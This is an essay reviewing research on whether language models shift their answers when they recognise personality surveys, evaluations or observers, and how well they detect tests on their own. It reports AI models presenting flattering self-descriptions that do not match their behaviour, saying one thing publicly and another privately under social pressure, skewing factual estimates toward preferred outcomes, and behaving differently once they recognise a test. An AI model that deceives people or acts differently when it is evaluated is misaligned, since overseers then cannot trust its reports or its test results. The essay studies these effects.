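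This is good evidence that a fixed reflex doesn't fully explain those models' behaviour, because the behaviour followed information about the grader that the models had learned elsewhere. It supports "recognises" in the limited sense that the models used such information across tasks, but it is weaker evidence for "wants". Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately leaves open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. To separate those possibilities, researchers would need to test whether a model still seeks approval when approval no longer serves the other aim.

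## Questionnaire studies: whether models answer more favourably when they recognise a survey

A single statement such as "I worry about things" gives a model few clues about why someone is asking, whereas twenty such statements in a row look like a personality test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to test whether models answer more favourably once they can recognise the survey.

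Their questionnaire has 100 items and measures the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions). People generally consider it desirable to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four. The model rated each item from 1 to 5. The researchers presented the items in batches of 1 to 20, started a new session for each batch so the model could not see earlier ones, and ran each version 30 times.

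GPT-4's average scores were fairly close to the middle of the scale when it answered one questionnaire item at a time. When it answered 20 at a time, the scores moved in the socially desirable direction on all five traits.

| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Shift, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
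| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 (downwards) |

The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI in *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that effects of this size never occur in humans. However, there is no human figure to compare it with, because no person has taken a questionnaire with their memory erased after every item.

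For the other models, Salecha and colleagues compared answers to items asked one at a time with answers to items asked in batches of ten. Scores shifted by 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.37 for text-davinci-002 (an older OpenAI model), 0.36 for PaLM 2, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2. Larger or newer models shifted more than others from the same company, but this pattern did not hold across companies. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

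The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise the survey. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Salecha and colleagues suggest that this ability is related to the size of the shift in answers, but the two correspond only loosely. Claude 3 recognised the survey almost every time and its answers shifted rather little, while GPT-3.5 recognised it less than half the time and its answers shifted more than those of Claude 3 Haiku. Recognition may be necessary for part of the effect, but it does not determine the size of the effect.

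When GPT-4 was told that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its answers moved in the socially desirable direction even if it saw only one item. The shift was about as large as with five unlabelled items.

### Other explanations for the shift

The single-item answers may be the unrepresentative ones, since a model with no context may choose 3 out of 5 as a hedge, and a longer batch may make it hedge less. The model can also see its earlier answers in a batch, so a slight favourable lean at the start could grow as it keeps its answers consistent. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing model personality, keeps earlier questions and answers in the conversation because they can affect later ones. Shuffling the items made little difference to Salecha and colleagues' results, but this doesn't rule out a consistency effect, because a model could keep its answers consistent in any order.

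The labelled single item has no earlier answers to be consistent with and is barely longer than an unlabelled one, so neither consistency nor prompt length can fully explain the more favourable answers. Another possible explanation is that the model hedges less. The label makes it clear that the question calls for a self-description, and the model may then give its default one, which could be favourable without any adjustment for an audience.

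The model might also be moving towards the answers that people typically give. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* cites human averages of 3.98 for openness, 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.18 for extraversion, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism, measured on a different Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4's single-item scores for openness and conscientiousness were below these averages, so part of the rise may have been a move towards typical human answers. With 20 items, however, GPT-4 went past the human average on every trait, and on neuroticism by a full point. The two questionnaires differ in wording, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

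A trait score near the middle can also hide answers that are nowhere near the middle. Personality questionnaires mix forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the trait score, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers it. A respondent who answers 4 both to "I worry about things" and to "I keep my cool" gets an average score for neuroticism, because the two answers cancel. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two influences by treating each answer as

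*answer = midpoint ± (trait − midpoint) + response bias + noise*

with a plus for forward-keyed items and a minus for reverse-keyed ones. The response bias is a pull towards one end of the scale, whatever the item asks.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, one item per session, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. If respondents differ mainly in their traits, those who agree more with the forward-keyed items should agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. People fit this pattern, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so a model that agreed more with one kind of item tended to agree more with the other. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same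 number to every item.

Meyer and colleagues argue that this bias is neither yes-saying nor social desirability. Yes-saying would push every model towards agreement, but some leaned towards disagreement. A tendency to give desirable answers would raise agreement with "I keep my cool" and lower it with "I worry about things", so their method would count it as a trait. The finding weakens the case for ranking models by personality. It matters less for Salecha and colleagues' result, because a favourable shift that all models share does not add to the variation between them. But it casts doubt on their starting point, because Meyer and colleagues' models also had trait scores near the midpoint when they saw one item at a time, and those scores reflected little of the items' content.

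Salecha and colleagues tested for yes-saying with two rewritten versions of the questionnaire. Agreement always meant a high trait score in the first and a low one in the second, where they reverse-coded every item, mostly by adding negations. GPT-4's shift towards desirable scores was 1.15 standard deviations in the first version and 0.54 in the second, compared with 1.22 in the standard mixture. If GPT-4 had simply agreed more in longer batches, four of the five traits should have moved in the undesirable direction in the reverse-coded version, but they did not. Yes-saying doesn't explain the drop to 0.54 very well either, because the shift in the standard mixture should then have fallen between the other two. The negations may have caused the drop, since language models handle them unreliably.

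Paraphrasing the items left the shift about the same, which is evidence against the explanation that models had memorised answers to particular sentences, though they may still have had broader knowledge of the test. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, examined 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. When given a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models produced text that was on average no closer to the original item than a general definition of the trait would be. GPT-5 did much better than most, and supplied a missing key word in 79% of items, compared with an average of 39%.

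Nearly all the models, however, could match items to the traits they measure, with an average score of 0.94 where 1 is perfect. Many could also produce a requested score. GPT-5 missed its target by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. A capable reader could work out that enjoying parties indicates extraversion without having seen the test, so matching items to traits is weak evidence of contamination. But a model could still use this knowledge if the items were paraphrased, and it would need nothing more to give the desirable answer. These results do not show that models aim for particular scores without being asked.

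### Models of 2025 and 2026

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, came closest to repeating the batch experiment on later models. In April 2025, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle as a random member of the public. They answered each item 100 times alone and 100 times with the rest of its questionnaire.

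In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly more favourable when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, and o1's from 13.5 to 11.2. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o's score hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, its score rising from 2.5 to 5.2.

These shifts look like social desirability bias, but in all 14 combinations they also brought the model closer to the published human average. With single items, the models' anxiety scores were between 13 and 16 out of 21, which indicates moderate to severe anxiety. With the whole questionnaire in view, the scores fell to between 7.6 and 10.1, closer to the general-population averages of about 3 that O'Malley cites. O'Malley warns that these averages come from particular populations and uses them only for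 orientation. Even so, a researcher who wanted a stand-in for the public would have got less realistic answers by presenting the items singly.

O'Malley also acknowledges that the design can't separate recognition from other effects of a longer prompt, such as a more clinical tone. Hedging could explain some of the single-item scores for anxiety and depression, which were at or a little above the middle of the scale. It doesn't explain the alcohol scores as well, because with single items the GPT-4o models answered near the bottom of the scale and the o1 models well above the middle. O'Malley calls for a replication with current models, including those from other developers, before anyone treats the effect as general.

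There is less evidence on newer models. *Effects of personality steering* reports that GPT-5 scored 4.69 for openness, 4.69 for conscientiousness, 4.27 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism, all considerably more desirable than the human averages. Its extraversion score, 3.10, was about the same as people's. The favourable profile has therefore mostly persisted, but without a single-item condition for comparison, these scores do not show whether recognising the questionnaire contributes to it.

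### Whether the answers predict conduct

A favourable self-description may be accurate. Developers train assistants to be patient and cooperative, so a model that calls itself agreeable may also behave agreeably. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, with no reliable change in extraversion or conscientiousness. The same training could have changed their behaviour to match, but researchers need an independent record of behaviour to check this, as they do with people.

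*The Personality Illusion* then compared 12 post-trained models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. The questionnaires covered the Big Five and self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. The behavioural tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test of social bias, factual questions on which the models had to state their confidence, and moral dilemmas on which a user disagreed with them. Human research suggests a direction for the link between each trait and each task. For instance, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Only about 24% of these links were statistically significant in the models, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model matched the human directions 82% of the time and was the only one to do reliably better than chance.

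The problem may be the Big Five questionnaire, which psychologists designed for people. A statement such as "I like to go to parties" has no obvious meaning for a chatbot. Two studies, each of 25 models, used statements that fit an assistant better.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, rewrote items from psychological questionnaires as statements about the advice a model gives, such as recommending that an angry person try to see the other side. From these statements they built 2,262 scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions, one of which fits the statement. In one scenario, the user has five minutes left to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human judges preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking. The researchers compared models' advice with their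 self-reports only on scenarios that divided the judges, because a model might rightly depart from its general tendency when one action is clearly better.

Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is the most direct evidence here of a self-report that is both favourable and wrong, but it is weakened because the midpoint of a rating scale is not equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice, and because the researchers had told the models to commit to one action. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict which of them would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice than the others. This result is firmer because it does not depend on the midpoint of either scale.

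In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models answered each item 30 times, and their answers grouped into five dimensions: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same dimensions.

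The average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Other language models also rated the replies, and their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the human ones, so unreliable ratings are not the main reason for the low average. People agreed most about which models were guarded, but the correlation with self-description for that trait was −0.14. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, although models that called themselves verbose did not reliably write more words. The models' answers about themselves were still highly consistent, so consistency is not a sign of accuracy.

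A low correlation does not show social desirability bias, because the errors could run in any direction. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. It isn't obvious which description is more flattering. Some evidence does point to favourable errors, including the impulsiveness result. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also reports that models avoid reporting less approved values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them in response to indirect prompts. The evidence that self-reports are inaccurate is much broader than the evidence that they are skewed favourably.

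### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's answers about a specific intention predict better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models both kinds of question before tasks like those in *The Personality Illusion*. A Big Five item might ask whether the model is cautious, while a specific item asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompts and correlated its answers with its behaviour across these runs. They gave the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones.

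In the same conversation, the specific questions reached an average correlation of 0.40 on honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, close to the human figure. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. The table gives the results for the specific questions, and its last column shows the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements, an indication of its stability.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
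|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias in word association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models gave similar questionnaire answers in both arrangements but behaved differently when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it without being told to. This is close to a demand characteristic, since the questions reveal which behaviour the study is about. A researcher who gave the questionnaire and the task together would mistake that influence for a stable disposition.

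On the social bias task, a model's associations were consistently more stereotyped when it stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Even so, anyone who took the stated intention at face value would be misled about the model's bias.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a reliably positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate. The correlation for the large Qwen model that had done best in *The Personality Illusion* fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

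These results are compatible with the negative studies. *The Personality Illusion* asked broad questions in separate sessions, the combination least likely to show a connection between self-reports and behaviour. Specific questions alone are not enough, since Contreras and Taubenfeld and colleagues asked about behaviour that matched what they measured and still found little agreement. Agreement also seems to depend on the behaviour being stable from one conversation to the next, or on the model's answers still being in its context when it acts. Contreras and Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked whether self-reports show which of 25 models is more cautious or more impulsive, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether they track changes within one model from run to run. A questionnaire could track those changes without showing how models differ from one another.

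Personas widen the gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, a persona described as agreeable made models rate themselves as much more agreeable but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to a user. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas made self-reports more stable across conversations but did not restore their link to behaviour in any model. This matters for simulations of AI societies that assign personalities to their agents. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026), which describes one such simulation, checks the assigned personalities with a questionnaire and explicitly limits its claims about the check to the questionnaire results. A simulation could pass this check even if its agents described themselves differently but behaved much the same.

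## Experiments that tell a model it is being watched

A questionnaire usually leaves the model to infer that someone is assessing it. Researchers can also test for a Hawthorne effect directly by giving a model the same task with and without an announced observer, who exists only as a sentence in the prompt. In some experiments the observer only reads the answers, while in others it evaluates them or has power over the character the model is playing.

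### Debates under five notices

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence is conscious. Four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, took ten turns each. Every agent first read the same description of the task, then a "critical notice" about who was watching. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo wrote five versions of the notice and ran 20 debates with each.

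They measured how varied the agents' vocabulary was with the type-token ratio:

*type-token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words*

The main outcome was the percentage increase in this ratio from the first round of a debate to the last. The researchers also recorded the average message length.

| Content of the notice | Rise in type-token ratio | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
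| University researchers are observing, recording and evaluating the debate | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| The same, without mention of a university | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An automated AI auditor is doing this, and no humans are observing | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| The session is closed and nobody is observing | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers are the intended audience, but are not observing or evaluating | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

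Vocabulary became more varied under all five notices, but the size of the rise differed between them, F(4, 94) = 2.79, p = .031. The differences in message length were statistically much clearer, F(4, 95) = 19.55, p < .001, but small, since agents with a university audience wrote only about 3% more than the others. The emotional tone of the messages did not differ significantly.

These statistics compare all five notices at once. When Covas and Hidalgo Toledo compared the notices in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference in vocabulary was between university researchers who evaluated and a university audience that did not (p = .034). The gap of 4.3 percentage points between university observers and no observer, the comparison that matters most for a Hawthorne effect, was not significant. A simple Hawthorne effect also does not explain why agents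 with an audience showed a smaller rise than agents in a supposedly closed session.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue from these figures that the model responds more to being evaluated than to having readers, and more to human evaluators than to an automated one. They warn that audits run by AI systems may therefore miss how a model behaves under human oversight. The evidence is thin, because the figure for the AI auditor does not differ significantly from any other. Given how much the debates varied, a study would need about 120 debates per notice to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.7 points between university researchers and an AI auditor. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo propose 40 to 50 for a follow-up.

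The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of what the agents in the AI-auditor condition read. The methods section describes strict monitoring by an automated system. The theoretical section calls the same condition "back-stage", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a place where the audience cannot see the performer. It also describes the condition as a rewording of the notice that nobody is observing. The condition's label, "paraphrase_implicit", fits the theoretical section's description better. If that description is right, the result is not evidence about AI auditors, and the gap between 22.2% and 20.6% only indicates how much the wording matters.

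Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report running the other four conditions twice, with 20 debates per condition in each run. The averages were identical to one decimal place in three conditions and differed by half a point in the fourth. With so few debates and this much variation, the averages of two independent runs should typically differ by one or two points, so the close agreement raises doubts about whether the runs were independent.

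All five notices also mention observation, including the one telling agents in the closed session that their responses were "absolutely NOT being observed". No group had a prompt that left observation out, so the experiment cannot show whether announcing an observer made vocabulary more varied or denying one made it less varied. By contrast, the hand-hygiene study of intensive-care clinicians used covert observation for its comparison, with no announcement about whether anyone was watching.

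### How text length distorts the measure

The type-token ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because a writer soon has to reuse words such as "the" and "is". The sentence "The model may read the prompt" has six words, five of them different, which gives a ratio of 0.83. If the writer adds "and the model may answer the prompt", the text has 13 words, but only "and" and "answer" are new. The ratio drops to 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54, although the style is the same.

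Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured the change from the first round to the last, so their result depends on whether messages became shorter or longer during the debate. If an agent opens with a 200-word message containing 120 different words and closes with a 100-word message in the same style, the closing message will contain more than half as many different words, perhaps 74. The ratio of different words to total words then rises from 0.60 to 0.74, an increase of 23%. Shortening the message can therefore produce, by itself, an increase about as large as those in the experiment.

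The average lengths in the table cannot rule this out, since each combines all ten rounds. In the example, the number of different words grows roughly as the 0.7th power of the length. At that rate, length would explain the whole 4.3-point gap between university observers and no observer if the final messages, relative to the first ones, were only about 11% shorter in the observed debates. Individual messages varied a great deal in length. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo quote from one of 431 characters and another of 1,347.

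The same problem affects the claim that an audience and an evaluator have separate effects, with the audience lengthening messages and the evaluator diversifying vocabulary. Agents with an audience wrote the longest messages and showed the smallest rise in vocabulary diversity. Length alone would produce this pattern if the extra text came late in the debate. Comparing equally long stretches of text from each round would show whether length explains the difference.

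Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also read the messages and found that both groups discussed the same philosophical theories, but observed agents used more numbered lists and bold headings, while unobserved agents wrote more flowing prose. The paper illustrates this difference with quotations but does not report how often each format occurred. The difference may be real, and it could itself raise the ratio, because lists leave out many connecting words.

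### Public and off-the-record replies

A change in what an agent recommends matters more than a change in its vocabulary. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss a decision over five rounds. At each turn, an agent gave a public reply, which the other agent saw, and an off-the-record reply. The researchers told the agent that the off-the-record reply would stay confidential. Each reply began with one of two labels, such as "promote" or "do not promote", so the researchers could count how often the public and off-the-record choices differed.

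In the three scenarios, a manager and a senior leader considered a colleague's promotion, a policy director and a coalition chair considered endorsing a climate bill, and a junior and a senior scientist considered submitting a manuscript. The manager, the policy director and the junior scientist were the agents under test, and their roles gave them reasons to disagree with the other person.

The researchers then varied the background. In some runs, it made agreement advantageous. For example, the senior leader had once secured the manager's promotion or would soon help judge the manager's next one. In other runs, the background strengthened the view that the agent's role already suggested, and a fifth of the runs had no added background. Ten models, three scenarios, five background conditions and five repeats made 750 runs.

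Without added background, the tested agent's public and private choices differed in 2.8% of turns. They differed in 0.5% of turns when the background strengthened the agent's existing view, and in 39.9% when it made agreement advantageous. For the other agent, which the pressure did not target, the rate stayed below 3% throughout.

The 2.8% is as informative about the Hawthorne effect as the 39.9%. In both cases, the agent had read that its counterpart would see one reply and not the other. Visibility alone changed almost nothing, and the replies diverged only when open disagreement could also have negative consequences for the agent.

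Models differed enormously in how they responded to this pressure. The table shows how often each tested agent's public and private choices differed.

| Model | No added background | Agreement favoured by a past event | Agreement favoured by a future one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
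| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |

An agent that gives way in both its public and private replies counts as consistent, so a low figure does not mean that a model resisted the pressure. When a future event favoured agreement, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sided with its counterpart in a third of turns in public and a third in private, so its figure was 0%. Claude Opus 4.6 sided with its counterpart in 36% of public replies and 27% of private ones, compared with 1% of each without added background. GPT-5.4 did so in every public reply and a third of the private ones.

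Each percentage in the table comes from 75 turns in only 15 runs, and an agent that has taken a position tends to keep it. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues give a standard error of 1.3 points for the 39.9%, but that is about right only if all 1,500 turns behind it were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. This casts little doubt on the rise from 3% to 40%, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

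The effect was also weaker on measures other than the choice of label. After the researchers removed the labels, a classifier rated 19.4% of the paired replies as contradictory under pressure, compared with 2.1% without it. The agents also filled in a survey in public and in private at each turn. On average, they rated the social and professional stakes only 3.2% of the scale higher in private, and much of this difference came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 16.3%.

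### Why a private reply is not a belief

Some off-the-record replies read like confessions, but they don't necessarily show that the model was hiding its real view in public. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote of the climate bill, "I only backed the Chair publicly to protect our standing".

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues rightly reject this conclusion. Both replies are outputs of the same model under different prompts, and a promise of confidentiality is itself a cue to imitate the franker way people write in private. A model could follow that cue whether or not it had a view on the bill.

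The private reply is sometimes less principled than the public one. In the promotion scenario, Grok 4 once stressed formal criteria in public, but off the record it wrote that it supported the candidate out of gratitude to the senior leader for a past favour.

Role-play could account for much of the split. In two of the three scenarios, the tested agent's role description already includes a private opinion. The manager is described as inclined to delay the promotion on documented evidence alone, and the policy director's description has a similar sentence about the bill. The added background then gives the agent a reason to hide that opinion. A novelist given the same notes would probably have the character say one thing in committee and another in confidence, without caring about the promotion itself.

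A researcher using a model in place of human participants may want this deference, because junior people also defer to senior ones in public. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues did not put people through the same scenarios, so there is no benchmark for judging whether a 40% split is realistic. A better test of the model itself would have it answer as an assistant, without playing a character.

The order of the replies could matter too. At every turn the agent first completed a survey and wrote a reply in private, then did both again in public. In the climate scenario the survey included the statement "The safest public position is not always the most policy-consistent one", which nearly reveals the hypothesis. Under the protocol, only public replies stayed in the conversation, so the private survey and reply should not have influenced the public reply. If anything did carry over, it would always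 have been in the same direction, and randomising the order would have removed this doubt.

From the second round on, the agent could see its earlier public statements when it wrote in private. Having a position to excuse or take back may have encouraged it to confess. This cannot explain every difference between public and private statements, since in one run DeepSeek V3.2 gave opposite answers in the two settings from the first turn.

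### Confidentiality, evaluation notes and whispers

An older experiment varied confidentiality without adding social pressure. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models, since replaced, for 30 biases. For social desirability bias, they used the 16 statements from the Marlowe–Crowne scale that apply to a language model, dropping 17 about emotions, thoughts and real-world interactions. They asked each model whether each statement was true of it. In one version they promised that the answer would stay confidential, and in the other they said it would be public and traceable to the model.

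Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 1 for a model that admits a fault in confidence and denies it in public. GPT-4o scored 0.09 on social desirability bias and 0.60 on anchoring. Averaged over all the models, social desirability bias ranked in the bottom third of the 30 biases. This agrees with the small effect of visibility alone in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' debates. A score near zero does not show that a model was candid, because a model that claims in both versions to have no faults also scores zero.

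Telling a model that it is being evaluated can have a different effect from telling it that others will read its answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, examined whether models' values distort their factual estimates. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that the answer will settle a bet, with a donation to a good cause if it exceeds a threshold and to a bad cause if it does not. Other prompts reverse the two. The threshold is the model's own median answer when nobody mentions a bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time:

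*bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)*

Bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means roughly 90% of their estimates led to the good donation. For GPT-5.6, bias was 0.16, and 58% of estimates did.

When the researchers began the prompt with a note saying it was an evaluation, the bias fell on average. Some models also remark on their own that a prompt looks like a test. The decrease suggests that the models treated an evaluation as a reason to be accurate. If they had been shifting their estimates to appear virtuous to an observer, the note would probably have increased the bias. Some models may still have become more biased, since the result is an average, and it may not carry over to tests where accuracy is less obviously the goal.

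*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents with private channels. Ten agents talked for 16 turns while an automated facilitator moved the conversation from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. An agent could speak to everyone, whisper to particular agents or write a monologue that only the researcher would see. Fukui ran more than 600 simulations with four models in Japanese and English.

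Fukui varied the ethical instructions in the prompt and kept the channels the same, so these simulations do not measure the effect of being watched. The study's "dissociation index" rises when agents produce more monologue relative to their other output, use more protective language or use less sexual language. It does not directly compare what an agent wrote in private with what it said in public, so an agent that voiced the same concern in both places could score high.

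Even an explicit instruction can have different effects across models and languages. With Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese, a short list of ethical rules raised the index by 0.80 standard deviations, and adding reasons for the rules lowered it by 0.68. Llama did not show this pattern in English, and none of the other three models showed it in either language. A notice that changes how GPT-5.2 writes may likewise have no effect, or a different effect, on another model.

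### Whether an observer is just another instruction

The large effects occur in role-played decisions where the observer has power over the agent's character, and mainly in GPT-5.4, GLM-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A counterpart who only reads the reply makes little difference. Announcing an evaluation reduces one kind of bias in estimates, and university evaluators may change GPT-5.2's style, though length could explain that result. It is less clear whether observation itself causes any of these effects.

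A nurse who notices someone with a clipboard learns that she is being observed, but nobody has asked her to do anything. A model may treat the news that it is being observed as an instruction, because both come through the prompt and post-training rewards the model for acting on what the prompt contains. In the consciousness debates, for example, the notice told the agents that their ethical alignment and the way they represented their own nature were among the things being evaluated. In a debate about whether AI is conscious, that is a strong hint about where to be careful, so the notice introduced demand characteristics as well as an observer.

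The evaluation note may also have worked as an indirect request for accuracy. In another task by Betley and colleagues, coding agents graded pieces of text and gave higher marks to those labelled as the work of more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. A plain instruction can therefore have an effect on one bias similar to the effect the evaluation note had on another. The tasks are too different to establish that the note and the instruction work in the same way, but explaining the note's effect as a response to an implied instruction is at least as simple as explaining it as a response to being watched.

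Covas and Hidalgo Toledo did not use two controls that would help explain why telling agents about an observer changed their writing. The first is a notice of the same length and urgency about something irrelevant, such as the location of the server. If this changed the agents' writing as much as the notice about the observer did, observation would not be the cause. The second is to state what the observer prefers and then reverse the preference, much as Højmark and colleagues did with graders. An agent whose answers follow the stated preference is acting on a demand characteristic, whereas a change that stays the same under opposite preferences would be closer to a Hawthorne effect.

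The unobserved condition, in which researchers tell the model that nobody is watching, works only if the model accepts that statement. The statement is false, because the researchers record every answer, and a model may have learned this from published descriptions of similar studies. Not mentioning observation in the prompt avoids the false statement, but the model may then infer from the task that someone is testing it.

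## Studies of models that recognise a test unprompted

Researchers have studied unprompted recognition mainly in safety tests, which check, for instance, whether a model refuses harmful requests or stays honest when lying would be to its advantage. A model that detects a test may write that it has detected one or act differently because of it, but it need not do either. For example, a model might recognise an arithmetic problem from a well-known benchmark (a standard set of test questions), say nothing about it, and give the same answer it would give to a pupil asking for help with homework.

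### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure detection is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Their best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, sets this against a human score of about 0.92. The score, known as AUROC, is

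*the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a random ordinary one*

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that labels everything a test also scores 0.5, because it rates real tests no higher than anything else. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one non-test, it rated the test higher about five times in six.

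In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 older and newer models 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript and rated it by the share of answers that pointed to a test. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, and scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's.

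Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 in one study and 0.76 in the other, so the result depends a good deal on the transcripts and the questions. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.89 is slightly below the human score, but people judged a different set, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

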